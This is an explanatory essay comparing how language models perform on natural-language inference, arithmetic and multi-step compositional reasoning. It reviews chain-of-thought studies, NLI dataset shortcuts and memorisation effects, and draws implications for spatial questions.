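# Why language models find language-based reasoning easier than arithmetic and multi-step composition, and what this means for spatial questions

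## The three kinds of reasoning being compared

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on an enormous amount of it. This training gives it abilities most people would call reasoning. It can tell whether one sentence follows from another, do arithmetic, and work through problems in which each step depends on the one before. These abilities are uneven, and they do not develop in the same order as in people, who learn to add as small children and few of whom ever prove a new theorem.

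Language models can now prove new theorems but still make mistakes in addition. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) highlighted a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimisation problems, and a method of multiplying integers that beats a speed barrier dating from the 1960s. Six weeks later Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Earlier that year, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) had tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on adding two numbers. Every model that worked without running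 code became less accurate as the numbers grew longer.

Different conditions explain part of the puzzle. The sums came from 2025 models, and the prompt ended with "Write just the answer." The Riemann proof runs to millions of lines, with the intermediate steps written out and a checker to catch errors. So the two cases differ in how much the models wrote down, as well as in the kind of mathematics. But the weakness has not gone away. In October 2026, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) still called language models notoriously unreliable at arithmetic in *Close enough?*, while noting that commercial ones often hand larger calculations to a tool.

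### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write in tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and averages about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. GPT-5 splits long numbers into groups of three digits, with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end, so 1854 becomes 185 and 4. Google's Gemma 3 splits numbers into single digits.

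A language model runs its network once from input to output for each token it writes. Each run is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text. Every pass goes through the same fixed stack of layers, dozens of them in a modern model, so the model uses the same number of layers per token whether the question is easy or hard.

This is why it matters whether a model can write anything before it answers. A direct answer contains only the answer's own tokens. Written steps, called a chain of thought, put other tokens first, and later passes can read them back. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the number 1854. As a direct answer, it is two tokens, 185 and 4. In a chain of thought, it might come at the end of "1856 minus 2 equals 1854", where the model has written 1856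 before it subtracts.

The contrast resembles that between mental arithmetic and arithmetic on paper, except that a direct answer can also take several passes. A twenty-digit sum written in three-digit groups takes seven tokens, and the model writes the leading digits first, whereas the method children learn at school starts from the right.

Experimenters get direct answers from models in a few ways. Bolton and colleagues gave small models a bare expression ending in an equals sign and limited their output to ten tokens, which leaves almost no room for working. Sprague and colleagues told models to "immediately generate the answer" and then checked how early in the output the answer appeared.

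Reasoning models, which developers train to write long intermediate steps before answering, make this harder. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert credits them, along with the wider practice of using more computation during generation, with a massive step in performance from the end of 2024 onwards. Their training relies heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model practises on problems whose answers a program can check and gets a reward for correct ones. The blog post *what is reasoning* explains that the intermediate steps are ordinary text that the model writes into a scratchpad.

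Commercial services usually hide that text. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden reasoning tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request to set the reasoning effort to "none". A user who asks one of them for just the answer will see nothing else, but that doesn't make it a direct answer in the sense used here. The same caution applies to the sums of Bie and colleagues, because their prompt controlled what GPT-5 displayed, and a reasoning model can write a good deal before it displays anything. Clean evidence on direct answers has to come mostly from older models, smaller ones, or models that let the experimenter switch the steps off.

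A model can also pass the work to another program, which is called tool use. In an example from the documentation for Anthropic's *code execution tool*, Claude finds the mean and standard deviation of the numbers from one to ten by writing a short program, which a separate computer runs, and then reading and reporting the result. Unlike a network working through written steps, which still carries out every operation itself, a network using a tool only has to choose the right operation and copy the result correctly, though it can fail at either.

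### Inference, arithmetic and composition

Natural-language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled "neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs by showing people the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asking for new captions. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails "There are animals outdoors", leaves open "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", since the dogs can't be running and sitting at once.

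In this task, both sentences have to describe the same situation. Bowman and colleagues point out that "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat and the same sinking. This matters even more for spatial sentences, because "left of" can become "right of" when the speaker walks to the other side of the room.

The other is that the correct label depends on human agreement. When extra people labeled about 57,000 of the pairs, all five labels for a pair matched in 58% of cases, and at least three matched in 98%. Arithmetic, by contrast, means computing an exact number from other numbers, or comparing them, and the answer is right or wrong regardless of what people think. A single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

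A compositional task requires several operations, with the result of one feeding the next. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* gives the example of asking for the birth date of Frédéric Chopin's father. The model must first identify the father as Nicolas Chopin, then find when Nicolas was born. Each of these steps is called a hop, so this question has two.

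Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, turn the idea into something measurable by drawing a problem as a computation graph. Each node holds a value, and arrows run into it from the values it depends on. Take 7 × 49:

- 7 × 9 gives 63, so write 3 and carry 6 to the next column.
- 7 × 4 gives 28, and the carried 6 makes it 34.
- Putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

The longest chain here has four operations (multiply, carry, add, join), and Dziri and colleagues call its length the reasoning depth. They also measure width, which is roughly how many values the solver has to keep track of at once.

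These categories overlap. Multiplying 7 by 49 is both arithmetic and compositional. Inference also becomes compositional when it involves enough sentences. In the logic puzzle Einstein's riddle, the solver must combine fifteen plain clues, such as "The Englishman lives in the red house", to work out who owns the zebra. An everyday word problem can mix all three kinds of reasoning. Suppose Ana owns 48 chairs, moves half of them into the hall and buys 15 more. Does she now own more than 60? The reader must infer that the chairs in the hall still belong to Ana, add 15 to 48, and compare the total with 60.

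"Inference" and "arithmetic" describe what a problem is about, while "compositional" describes the structure of its solution. Comparing problems carelessly mixes up the two. If a model judges one short sentence pair correctly and then gets a forty-digit sum wrong, it could have failed because the sum is about numbers or because the sum takes dozens of steps that depend on each other.

Sprague and colleagues draw the line in a different and useful place. They count a problem as symbolic if people agree on a natural formal system for solving it. "12 × 4" qualifies, but a question about where on a river one could catch water in an upright cup doesn't, because it has no such system. They treat this as a spectrum, with murder mysteries somewhere in the middle, because the rule that the murderer has motive, means and opportunity is formal, but deciding from a story who had a motive is not. Spatial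 questions fall all along the spectrum. A test called Navigate, for example, looks like a task about finding one's way but mostly requires counting steps.

### A lamp, a table and a sofa

One small scene can carry all three kinds of reasoning. Take the floor plan of a room, with x growing to the right and y growing upward. A lamp stands at (1,2), a table at (4,6) and a sofa at (9,2). Now ask three things about it:

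(a) The lamp is left of the table. Is the table right of the lamp?

(b) The lamp is left of and below the table, and the table is left of and above the sofa. Where is the lamp relative to the sofa?

(c) From the coordinates, which is nearer the table, the lamp or the sofa?

Question (a) is natural-language inference with a single premise. It uses a qualitative spatial relation, one expressed in words, without numbers. The solver needs to know only that "left of" and "right of" are converses, and can ignore the coordinates.

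Question (b) also uses only words, but it is compositional. Neither sentence mentions the lamp and the sofa together, so the solver has to relate them through the table. It must also track left and right separately from above and below, since what holds for one direction may not hold for the other.

Question (c) requires arithmetic and is also compositional, because the solver must take differences between coordinates, combine them into two distances and compare those. It needs the Cartesian representation, which describes the scene by numerical coordinates. The verbal relations in (b) would not be enough, since "left of and below" could describe a lamp right beside the table or one across the room.

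### What "easier" can mean

The claim that models find one kind of reasoning easier than another can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The most obvious meaning of "easier" is higher accuracy on direct answers, but the accuracy expected from guessing depends on the form of the answer. A blind guess among entailment, contradiction and neutral is right about a third of the time, while a blind guess at a twenty-digit sum is essentially never right. A score of 60% on each therefore reflects very different amounts of skill, and a raw gap between an inference test and an addition test is weaker evidence than it seems about which is easier.

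"Easier" can also mean that accuracy declines more slowly as problems grow. This definition avoids some of that trouble, because it compares a task with larger versions of itself. Language-based reasoning also looks less easy by this measure. In 2023 experiments that Quanta Magazine describes, GPT-4 always solved Einstein's riddle with two houses and two attributes per house, but it succeeded 10% of the time with four of each and never with five. The clues are ordinary sentences, so digits can't be the cause of the steep decline.

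How quickly accuracy declines may depend as much on the model's method as on the task. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula for accuracy as numbers get longer. On plain addition, the formula fitted two of the three models but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt made all three models follow one fixed digit-by-digit procedure and write out each intermediate result, the formula fitted Gemini Pro too. The paper's preferred explanation, which is plausible, is that Gemini Pro had been using different methods for different lengths.

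The last meaning of "easier" is that a task needs written steps less. The gap between a model's score with steps and its score without them measures this need, and Sprague and colleagues found large gaps mainly in mathematics and formal logic. A small gap may mean that the model already does well without steps, or that it does badly and steps don't help, so it doesn't prove that a task is easy. Sprague and colleagues saw no overall gain from written steps on MuSiQue, even though its questions are built to require combining several facts.

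For the newest reasoning models this gap can be impossible to measure, because the reasoning steps can't be turned off. OpenAI's models use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks, according to its guide, and the service reports the exact number with each response. As a rough substitute, comparing those counts for questions like (a) and (c) would give some idea of which is harder for the model, even when it gets both right.

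## How large the difference is, with and without written steps

Sprague and colleagues made the broadest measurement so far of how much written steps help. They published it in September 2024, just as the first reasoning models were appearing, so it covers ordinary models prompted either to answer at once or to work step by step.

Half of the study is a survey, for which Sprague and colleagues took all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 110 that had tested the same model on the same dataset with and without written steps. This gave them 1,218 comparisons. Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (ones a program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logical reasoning. In all the other categories together, including entailment and commonsense, accuracy averaged 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Sprague and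 colleagues don't count that 0.7-point difference in favor of written steps, because steps use more computation and a direct method with the same amount (pooling the answers to several prompts, for example) might have done as well.

Written steps helped a lot on a few tasks outside mathematics and logic, including Navigate, the step-counting test from the BIG-bench collection. The model reads a description of a walk as a series of steps and turns and must say whether the walker ends up back at the start. Sprague and colleagues attribute the gain to the counting, so Navigate is weak evidence that written steps help with relations like "left of", which involve no counting.

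For the other half of the study they ran their own tests, with 14 models from Llama 2 7B up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Kind of task | Direct answer | Written steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
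| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |

They use "soft reasoning" for questions that rely on common sense and ordinary language but need more than a simple inference, such as the murder mysteries.

The biggest single gain was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. Llama 3.1 8B rose 66.9 points with written steps, from 18.5% to 85.4%. GPT-4o gained less, 37 points, mostly because it already got 58.8% right without them. Leaving out GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, raises the average gain on mathematical tests from 28 points to about 37. The models scored about 24% on GPQA with or without written steps, about what guessing would give.

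Calculation explains much of the gain in the knowledge row, too. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Sprague and colleagues sorted its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's answer, and found that questions with one accounted for up to 95% of the gain from written steps. This share varied widely between models, and was 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama 2 7B. Steps added only two to six points on MMLU in total, so small changes shift the share a lot. The share is steadier on MMLU Pro, a harder version on which steps added up to 20 points. There it was about 80% or more for every model except Mistral 7B.

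### Planning and execution

To explain why the gains cluster around calculation, Sprague and colleagues split each problem into planning and execution. Planning means turning the question into something formal, such as an equation, and execution means solving it. In one of their examples, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. Here, planning means writing the true number as 48 ÷ 1.2, and execution means calculating that this equals 40.

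They had models write the plan as a Python program for word problems, or as statements in formal logic for logic problems. Then they tried three ways of carrying it out. The model could answer straight from the plan, work through it in written steps, or hand it to a symbolic solver, an ordinary program that runs the plan exactly. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B as percentages.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
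|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Written steps only | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then solver | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

On GSM8K, having a written plan raised accuracy by only three points. Even after writing a program that solved the problem, the model couldn't determine the program's output without working through it line by line.

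The solver pulled ahead on GSM8K-Hard, which uses the same problems with larger numbers. Accuracy with written steps fell from 96.1% to 47.8%, while the solver got 68.0%. Unlike a model working in written steps, a Python interpreter multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as one-digit ones. The solver's advantage was just as large on ContextHub, a set of logic problems in simple English (the table shows its easier deductive questions).

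The solver can't fix a bad plan, though. FOLIO also consists of logic problems in English, but here the solver did no better than written steps. About 17% of Llama 3.1 70B's translations into formal logic would not run, compared with 47% of Mistral 7B's. Sprague and colleagues conclude that written steps are a poor but universal approximation to a solver, which seems right for arithmetic, but a solver helps much less when the difficulty lies in translating the English.

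Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, separated the two stages, writing an expression and evaluating it, more cleanly by testing each one alone on the same problems. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Separate versions asked the model to give the amount earned, to evaluate 12 × (50/60), or to write that expression without evaluating it. A fourth version replaced the numbers with letters, so the right answer was x × (y/60). Averaged over four models, written steps added 62.8 points on the full problem and 58.7 on evaluating the expression, but only 17.6 on writing the expression with numbers and 6.7 on writing it with letters.

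The underlying problem stays the same in this comparison, so its topic can't explain the difference. The comparison is slightly unfair to the arithmetic, though, because an expression takes several tokens to write and the model can read back each part before it writes the next. A "direct" expression therefore gets a little of the help that written steps provide, while the answer 10 gets almost none. Planning is also still hard for small models, since Llama 3 8B got only 45.7% of the letter versions right.

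Cheng and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3 8B while it answered addition and subtraction problems in a single pass. The operation (plus or minus) appeared around layers 13 and 14, the numbers appeared in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began around layer 18. To test whether these signals drove the answer, they copied the internal state from a subtraction problem into an addition problem, and the model's answer changed from 5 + 3 = 8 to 5 − 3 = 2. So the model seems to plan before it calculates, even when it writes nothing down. They used only one- and two-step problems because models often fail longer ones in a single pass.

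Some problems don't divide neatly into planning and execution. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, tested models on the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers. With 2, 4, 6 and 6, one answer is (6 + 2 − 4) × 6. There is no equation to translate, and the arithmetic is trivial, but the player has to search through many combinations. Rahman and Mishra first dropped three of their eight candidate models for scoring below 80% on basic arithmetic. The models in the main test all scored at least 86%, so these scores overstate how well models in general calculate. Even so, these models struggled with the game.

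### What changed with reasoning models

The 2024 pattern still holds for models that don't have a hidden reasoning phase. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three such models on 800 questions from each of several benchmarks, and capped most direct answers at 32 tokens to leave no room for written steps. Written steps added about 60 points on both GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH, but only 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

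It has become hard to say what counts as a direct answer from newer models, because many of them reason without being asked to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. When the researchers told 29 open-weight models not to show any working under any circumstances, the models still wrote long answers a third of the time. To get a true direct answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

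For a strong model, forcing a direct answer instead of merely asking for one makes a large difference to the measured gain from written steps. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode switched off gained only 2.7 points from written steps when compared with the requested direct answer, but 16.0 points when compared with the forced one. The first gain was small because the model wrote long answers to 79% of the questions despite the request, not because it could do the mathematics without written steps.

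This problem affects Sprague and colleagues' own tests less, because their direct answers began on average within about the first 60 characters of output. Their literature survey has no such safeguard. It may understate how much written steps help in mathematics, because the open-weight models wrote out reasoning without being asked more often in mathematics than in logic and language tasks, and more often on harder questions.

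The forced answers also suggest that the gap between kinds of task shrinks as models improve. Written steps added 6.1 points to Qwen4-Max's score on GSM8K, about a tenth of what they had added for Llama 3.1 8B in 2024, because Qwen4-Max could answer most of those word problems without them. They added 16.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of logic and language tasks, which is slightly more than they added on competition mathematics. Some BIG-Bench Hard tasks are algorithmic, so the gain may not come from language tasks alone, but it no longer looks as though written steps help only with arithmetic.

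Results on purely verbal tasks are more mixed, and difficulty seems to matter a lot. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares models that grade chatbot answers with thinking on and off. On ordinary chat, 93.4% of the judgements were right either way. On a harder set of these judgements, thinking corrected 22.5% of cases that the model otherwise got wrong. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) finds a similar pattern in sentiment analysis. Thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on a dataset of fine-grained emotions, but on film reviews the models that reasoned averaged 86.7, against 91.5 for those that didn't.

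Reasoning models can also do worse than their ordinary counterparts. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests models on working out what other people believe or want. Reasoning models did better on one benchmark, ToMBench, but worse in every pairing on another, ToMATO. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), they did better on four of six benchmarks but worse on LogiQA2, a test of verbal arguments. The paper's explanation is that LogiQA2 rewards recognising the structure of an argument quickly. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why extra time to think should make recognition worse.

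The 2024 finding that written steps help with mathematics but not language is still a fair description of ordinary models on standard benchmarks. However, written steps can also help a lot on hard language tasks, and they may do nothing or cause harm on easy tasks of any kind. It was never clear how much of the difference was due to mathematics itself.

### What a small gain means

Written steps can add almost nothing either because models already answer most questions correctly or because they fail with or without steps. Sprague and colleagues' full results contain examples of both, so their table doesn't rank tasks by difficulty, and the lack of gain on commonsense questions doesn't show that those questions are easy. On ARC-Easy, another set of school science questions, the 14 models averaged 92.8% with a direct answer and 93.6% with steps, because there was almost nothing left to improve.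 On the analytical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, they averaged 25.9% with a direct answer and 28.0% with steps, while guessing among its five options would give 20%. The models did poorly on these puzzles even though the wording can be simple. One asks for a three-day schedule of student talks under conditions such as "Tuesday is the only day on which George can give a report".

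Written steps don't always help with language, even when the task is to understand a single sentence. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tests people and models on sentences that readers tend to misparse, including garden-path sentences such as the classic "The horse raced past the barn fell". People answered 28.3% of the questions correctly on average. The models did worse on garden-path sentences than on the other structures, and thinking often didn't improve their answers.

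The answer format makes the comparison less fair. Twelve of the 20 datasets are multiple choice, and three more have fixed labels such as true and false. Lucky guesses raise the direct scores on all of these but hardly at all on GSM8K, so GSM8K has much more room for improvement. Format can't explain the whole difference, though, because MuSiQue also requires a short written answer, and its average was 63.5% without written steps and 62.4% with them.

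The 20 datasets also don't include a plain test of natural-language inference like the one Bowman and colleagues built, which is the evidence this subject needs most. FOLIO comes closest, because its labels are true, false and unknown, and written steps raised the average there from 58.1% to 64.7%. That gain is modest but much larger than the 0.9 points for commonsense. The literature survey does include entailment, but its results depend on datasets that sometimes let a model guess the label from shortcuts in the wording.

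High scores on language benchmarks could also come from memory. The three models Kurtulush tested scored between 82% and 95% on the ARC Challenge without written steps. When the benchmark came out in 2018, no system did significantly better than guessing. Models have improved a lot since then, but the questions have also been public for years, and Kurtulush warns that the models may have seen them during training. If so, written steps add nothing because the model is recalling an answer. This is less of a concern for GSM8K, since models that remembered its answers would presumably score higher than the 14% to 40% they got without steps.

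### Comparing tasks of equal difficulty

The obvious remedy is to compare inference and arithmetic problems that are equally difficult, but no published study appears to have done this. Researchers would also have to decide what "equally difficult" means. They could match problems on how often models get them right without written steps, then see which kind gains more from steps. Or they could match them on the number of dependent operations, then see whether models handle words better than numbers. The second comparison is closer to what people usually mean when they say that models find language easier.

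The limited evidence suggests that the number of operations matters a lot. Kurtulush compared questions within the same benchmark and found that accuracy without written steps fell steadily as the number of dependent steps rose, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly level. The questions were all of the same kind, so the difference between language and mathematics can't explain the decline. Numbers also seem to add difficulty of their own, since Cheng and colleagues found that the same problem got much easier when the model only had to write the expression.

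The closest thing to a difficulty-adjusted comparison covers only different levels of reasoning effort. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) wrote 820 new problems and used a statistical model that jointly estimates each problem's difficulty and each AI model's ability. In simplified form, the log-odds of a good score are a × (θ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. Because b accounts for difficulty, researchers can compare gains in θ across categories even when one has harder problems than another.

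Going from low to medium thinking raised θ by 0.42 on spatial and intuitive problems, 0.37 on quantitative ones, 0.31 on logical ones and 0.17 on constraint-satisfaction problems. For a problem with a = 1, a gain of 0.42 would lift an expected score from 50% to about 60%, and a gain of 0.17 would lift it to about 54%. So the gains still differ by category after accounting for difficulty, but by a factor of two or three, far less than the gap between commonsense and mathematics in 2024. From medium to high thinking, spatial problems gained only another 0.12 or 0.13, while logical problems gained another 0.26.

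These numbers can't settle the question, because models still reason in steps at the low thinking setting, so the comparison measures the gain from more steps rather than the gain from having any. Patel and colleagues also designed most of their problems to need several kinds of reasoning at once, and a language model sorted the problems into categories, none of which is natural-language inference.

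They did find that response length grew roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model. That supports using token counts as a rough measure of difficulty for models whose reasoning can't be switched off. Token counts are less reliable for comparing problems from different subjects. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models wrote more thinking tokens for science and engineering questions than for history questions, although their accuracy was similar. The extra thinking also had no statistically significant relationship with the improvement in accuracy. This is less surprising given that *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes the benchmark's 72 domains as ones where thinking brings little or no benefit. Still, if a model writes 500 tokens about a set of coordinates and 50 about a sentence, some of that difference may come from how much it usually writes on each kind of subject,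 rather than from difficulty.

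## How models judge whether one sentence follows from another

A model can tell in several ways that "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts "Two dogs are running through a field". It can use the meanings of "running" and "sitting", and its knowledge of typical events, since couches are usually indoors and fields aren't. For other pairs, it need only recognize a paraphrase, such as "purchased" for "bought", or it may have read the second sentence many times, as with "Google owns YouTube".

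These cues usually point to the same label, and there are only three labels. A model that misses one cue can rely on the others, and it can be quite unsure and still be right, as long as it rates the correct label above the other two. By contrast, the last digit of 48 + 15 depends only on the 8 and the 5, so the other digits can't help a model that gets it wrong. Errors also accumulate over long answers. A model that got each digit of a twenty-digit answer right 99% of the time, independently, would get the whole answer right only about 82% of the time.

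The same slack makes inference scores hard to interpret, because a cue can lead a model to the right label without any inference.

### Scores from 2015 to 2026

Bowman and colleagues released their caption pairs, known as SNLI, in 2015. Their best system at the time, a simple classifier that relied mostly on which words appeared in the two sentences, labeled 78.2% of the test pairs correctly.

Two later datasets are harder. MNLI (2018) draws on ten kinds of writing and speech instead of photo captions. For ANLI (2020), people wrote the second sentences to make a strong model answer wrongly. As *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) points out, the ANLI sentences therefore depend on fine details such as a date, a number or a comparison.

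The newest scores are from November 2026, when *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compared eight large language models with RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019 that learned the task from labeled sentence pairs. The table shows RoBERTa and five of the eight large models. The last two columns show how much of each model's lead over guessing remained when the researchers deleted every noun.

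| Model | MNLI accuracy (%) | ANLI accuracy (%) | MNLI lead kept without nouns (%) | ANLI lead kept without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 56.1 | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |

On MNLI, the best of the large models is only 1.5 points ahead of RoBERTa. The large models worked from an instruction alone, whereas RoBERTa was trained on hundreds of thousands of labeled examples, so the small lead is more impressive than it looks. The small gap may also mean that MNLI has little room for improvement, since people disagree about some of the labels. ANLI has more room. The larger version of OLMo 3 beat the smaller one by ten points on ANLI and by half a point on MNLI.

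Grok 4.7, the only one of these models that reasons before answering, did worst on MNLI and best on ANLI, though its scores come from only 400 pairs per dataset. One possible explanation is that careful reasoning helps when a label depends on an exact detail but hurts when the label records someone's loose everyday judgement.

No model in the table scored above 78% on ANLI. Inference is much harder when it depends on one particular number or date. These cases are also the most like arithmetic, because they leave the least room for imprecision.

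### Shortcuts in the datasets

Without its nouns, the pair about the dogs and the pets would read "Two are running through a" and "The are sitting on a". A person could hardly say what either sentence describes, though the contrast between "running" and "sitting" still hints at a contradiction. Yet RoBERTa got about 73% of MNLI pairs right with the nouns removed, keeping 72% of its 54.5-point lead over guessing on the intact pairs.

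Every system that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of its lead on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Something in MNLI other than the meaning of the sentences was helping. The models might have seen the MNLI pairs during training, or the wording might give the label away, since people asked to write a contradicting sentence often add a "not".

The wording of the second sentence alone carries a good deal of information about the answer. A simple classifier given only the second sentence of each pair got 54.3% of MNLI right, compared with about 33% for guessing. On ANLI it got 42% to 43%.

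To test whether memorization was helping the models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of the OLMo models for sentences from the datasets. If memorization was helping, the deletions should have lowered performance less on pairs whose first sentence appeared in that text. Only seven of 80 such comparisons across four models showed a clear difference, and those went in both directions. The search could find only exact matches, so it would have missed reworded copies.

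Their stronger test used 368 new pairs, with first sentences from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen. Two other language models wrote the second sentences, and volunteers checked the labels. Of these pairs, 168 imitated MNLI's style and 148 avoided its known giveaways. After the researchers removed the nouns, the eight models kept 50% to 75% of their lead on the MNLI-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the pairs that avoided the giveaways. The researchers then kept only the nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never". This reversed the order, with the seven models tested keeping 42% to 59% of their lead on the MNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the others.

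This is convincing evidence that models use the giveaways when they can, but it doesn't show that they need them. On the intact pairs without giveaways, all eight models got between 93% and 98% right. These were easy pairs, though. The researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label, and most had a single checker. The result shows that models can judge plain sentence pairs correctly, but not that they can judge hard ones.

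### Conclusions that a model remembers as true

Models can also answer from memory without having seen the test itself. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions, each with passages of evidence. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence from 1,519 yes/no questions, six models kept 64% to 89% of their lead over chance. The wording of the questions didn't reveal the answers, so the models were probably relying on what they had learned about medicine. This is a problem if the user wants to know whether a particular document supports a claim.

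McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They first asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether each conclusion was true, false or unknown, without showing them the premise. They then replaced the relation in the premise with a random one, keeping the names and the conclusion the same. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't, so a model that says it does is making a mistake.

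All three models made this mistake about twice as often when they had already called the conclusion true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the conclusion, which seems too few to explain a doubling. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

Names seem to trigger the memory. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and this holds for any exporter and any food. But when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with other common ones, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. With rare names it was 66.5%. So having a lot of training text about something made the models worse at drawing new inferences about it.

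The effect on scores can be large. McKenna and colleagues split their sentence pairs into those where memory suggests the right label and those where it suggests the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. The size of the drop depends on the model and the data. On RTE-1, an older and more varied test, PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4.

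*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) treats this bias as a different fault from the giveaways in MNLI, because it comes from a model's general training rather than from how people wrote a test. The paper's method has the model write other factual examples of the same inference, then uses its answers to those as extra evidence. This makes use of the bias, since the model can reason about statements it recalls.

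McKenna and colleagues tested three models from 2023 or earlier, all of which scored near chance unless the prompt included worked examples. The BioASQ result suggests that newer models still answer from memory when they can, but it doesn't show whether memory would override a premise in the prompt.

### Believable conclusions

People have a similar weakness. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and language models on the same newly written problems, some consistent with common knowledge and some contradicting it.

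In the simplest problems, a model read an opening such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and chose between the endings "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". The second ending is correct but absurd. Models and people still scored highly, and Lampinen and colleagues found no significant difference between absurd and sensible problems. This is a good sign for spatial questions, because going from "bigger" to "smaller" is the same kind of step as going from "left of" to "right of".

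Belief did matter in syllogisms, which require combining two premises. Suppose all students read, and some people who read are professors. It doesn't follow that some students are professors, because the professors who read might all be non-students. But people readily accept such an argument when its conclusion sounds true, and so did the models. All the models, from GPT-3.5 to Google's PaLM 2, were significantly more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one.

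The pattern was similar in the Wason selection task, where the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. Earlier research had found that people do much better when the rule is a familiar one about drinking age than when it pairs letters with numbers. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new rules and tested five models. Three did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and the other two showed the same tendency more weakly. Belief seems to matter most when the logic is hard, which fits the near-perfect scores on puddles and seas.

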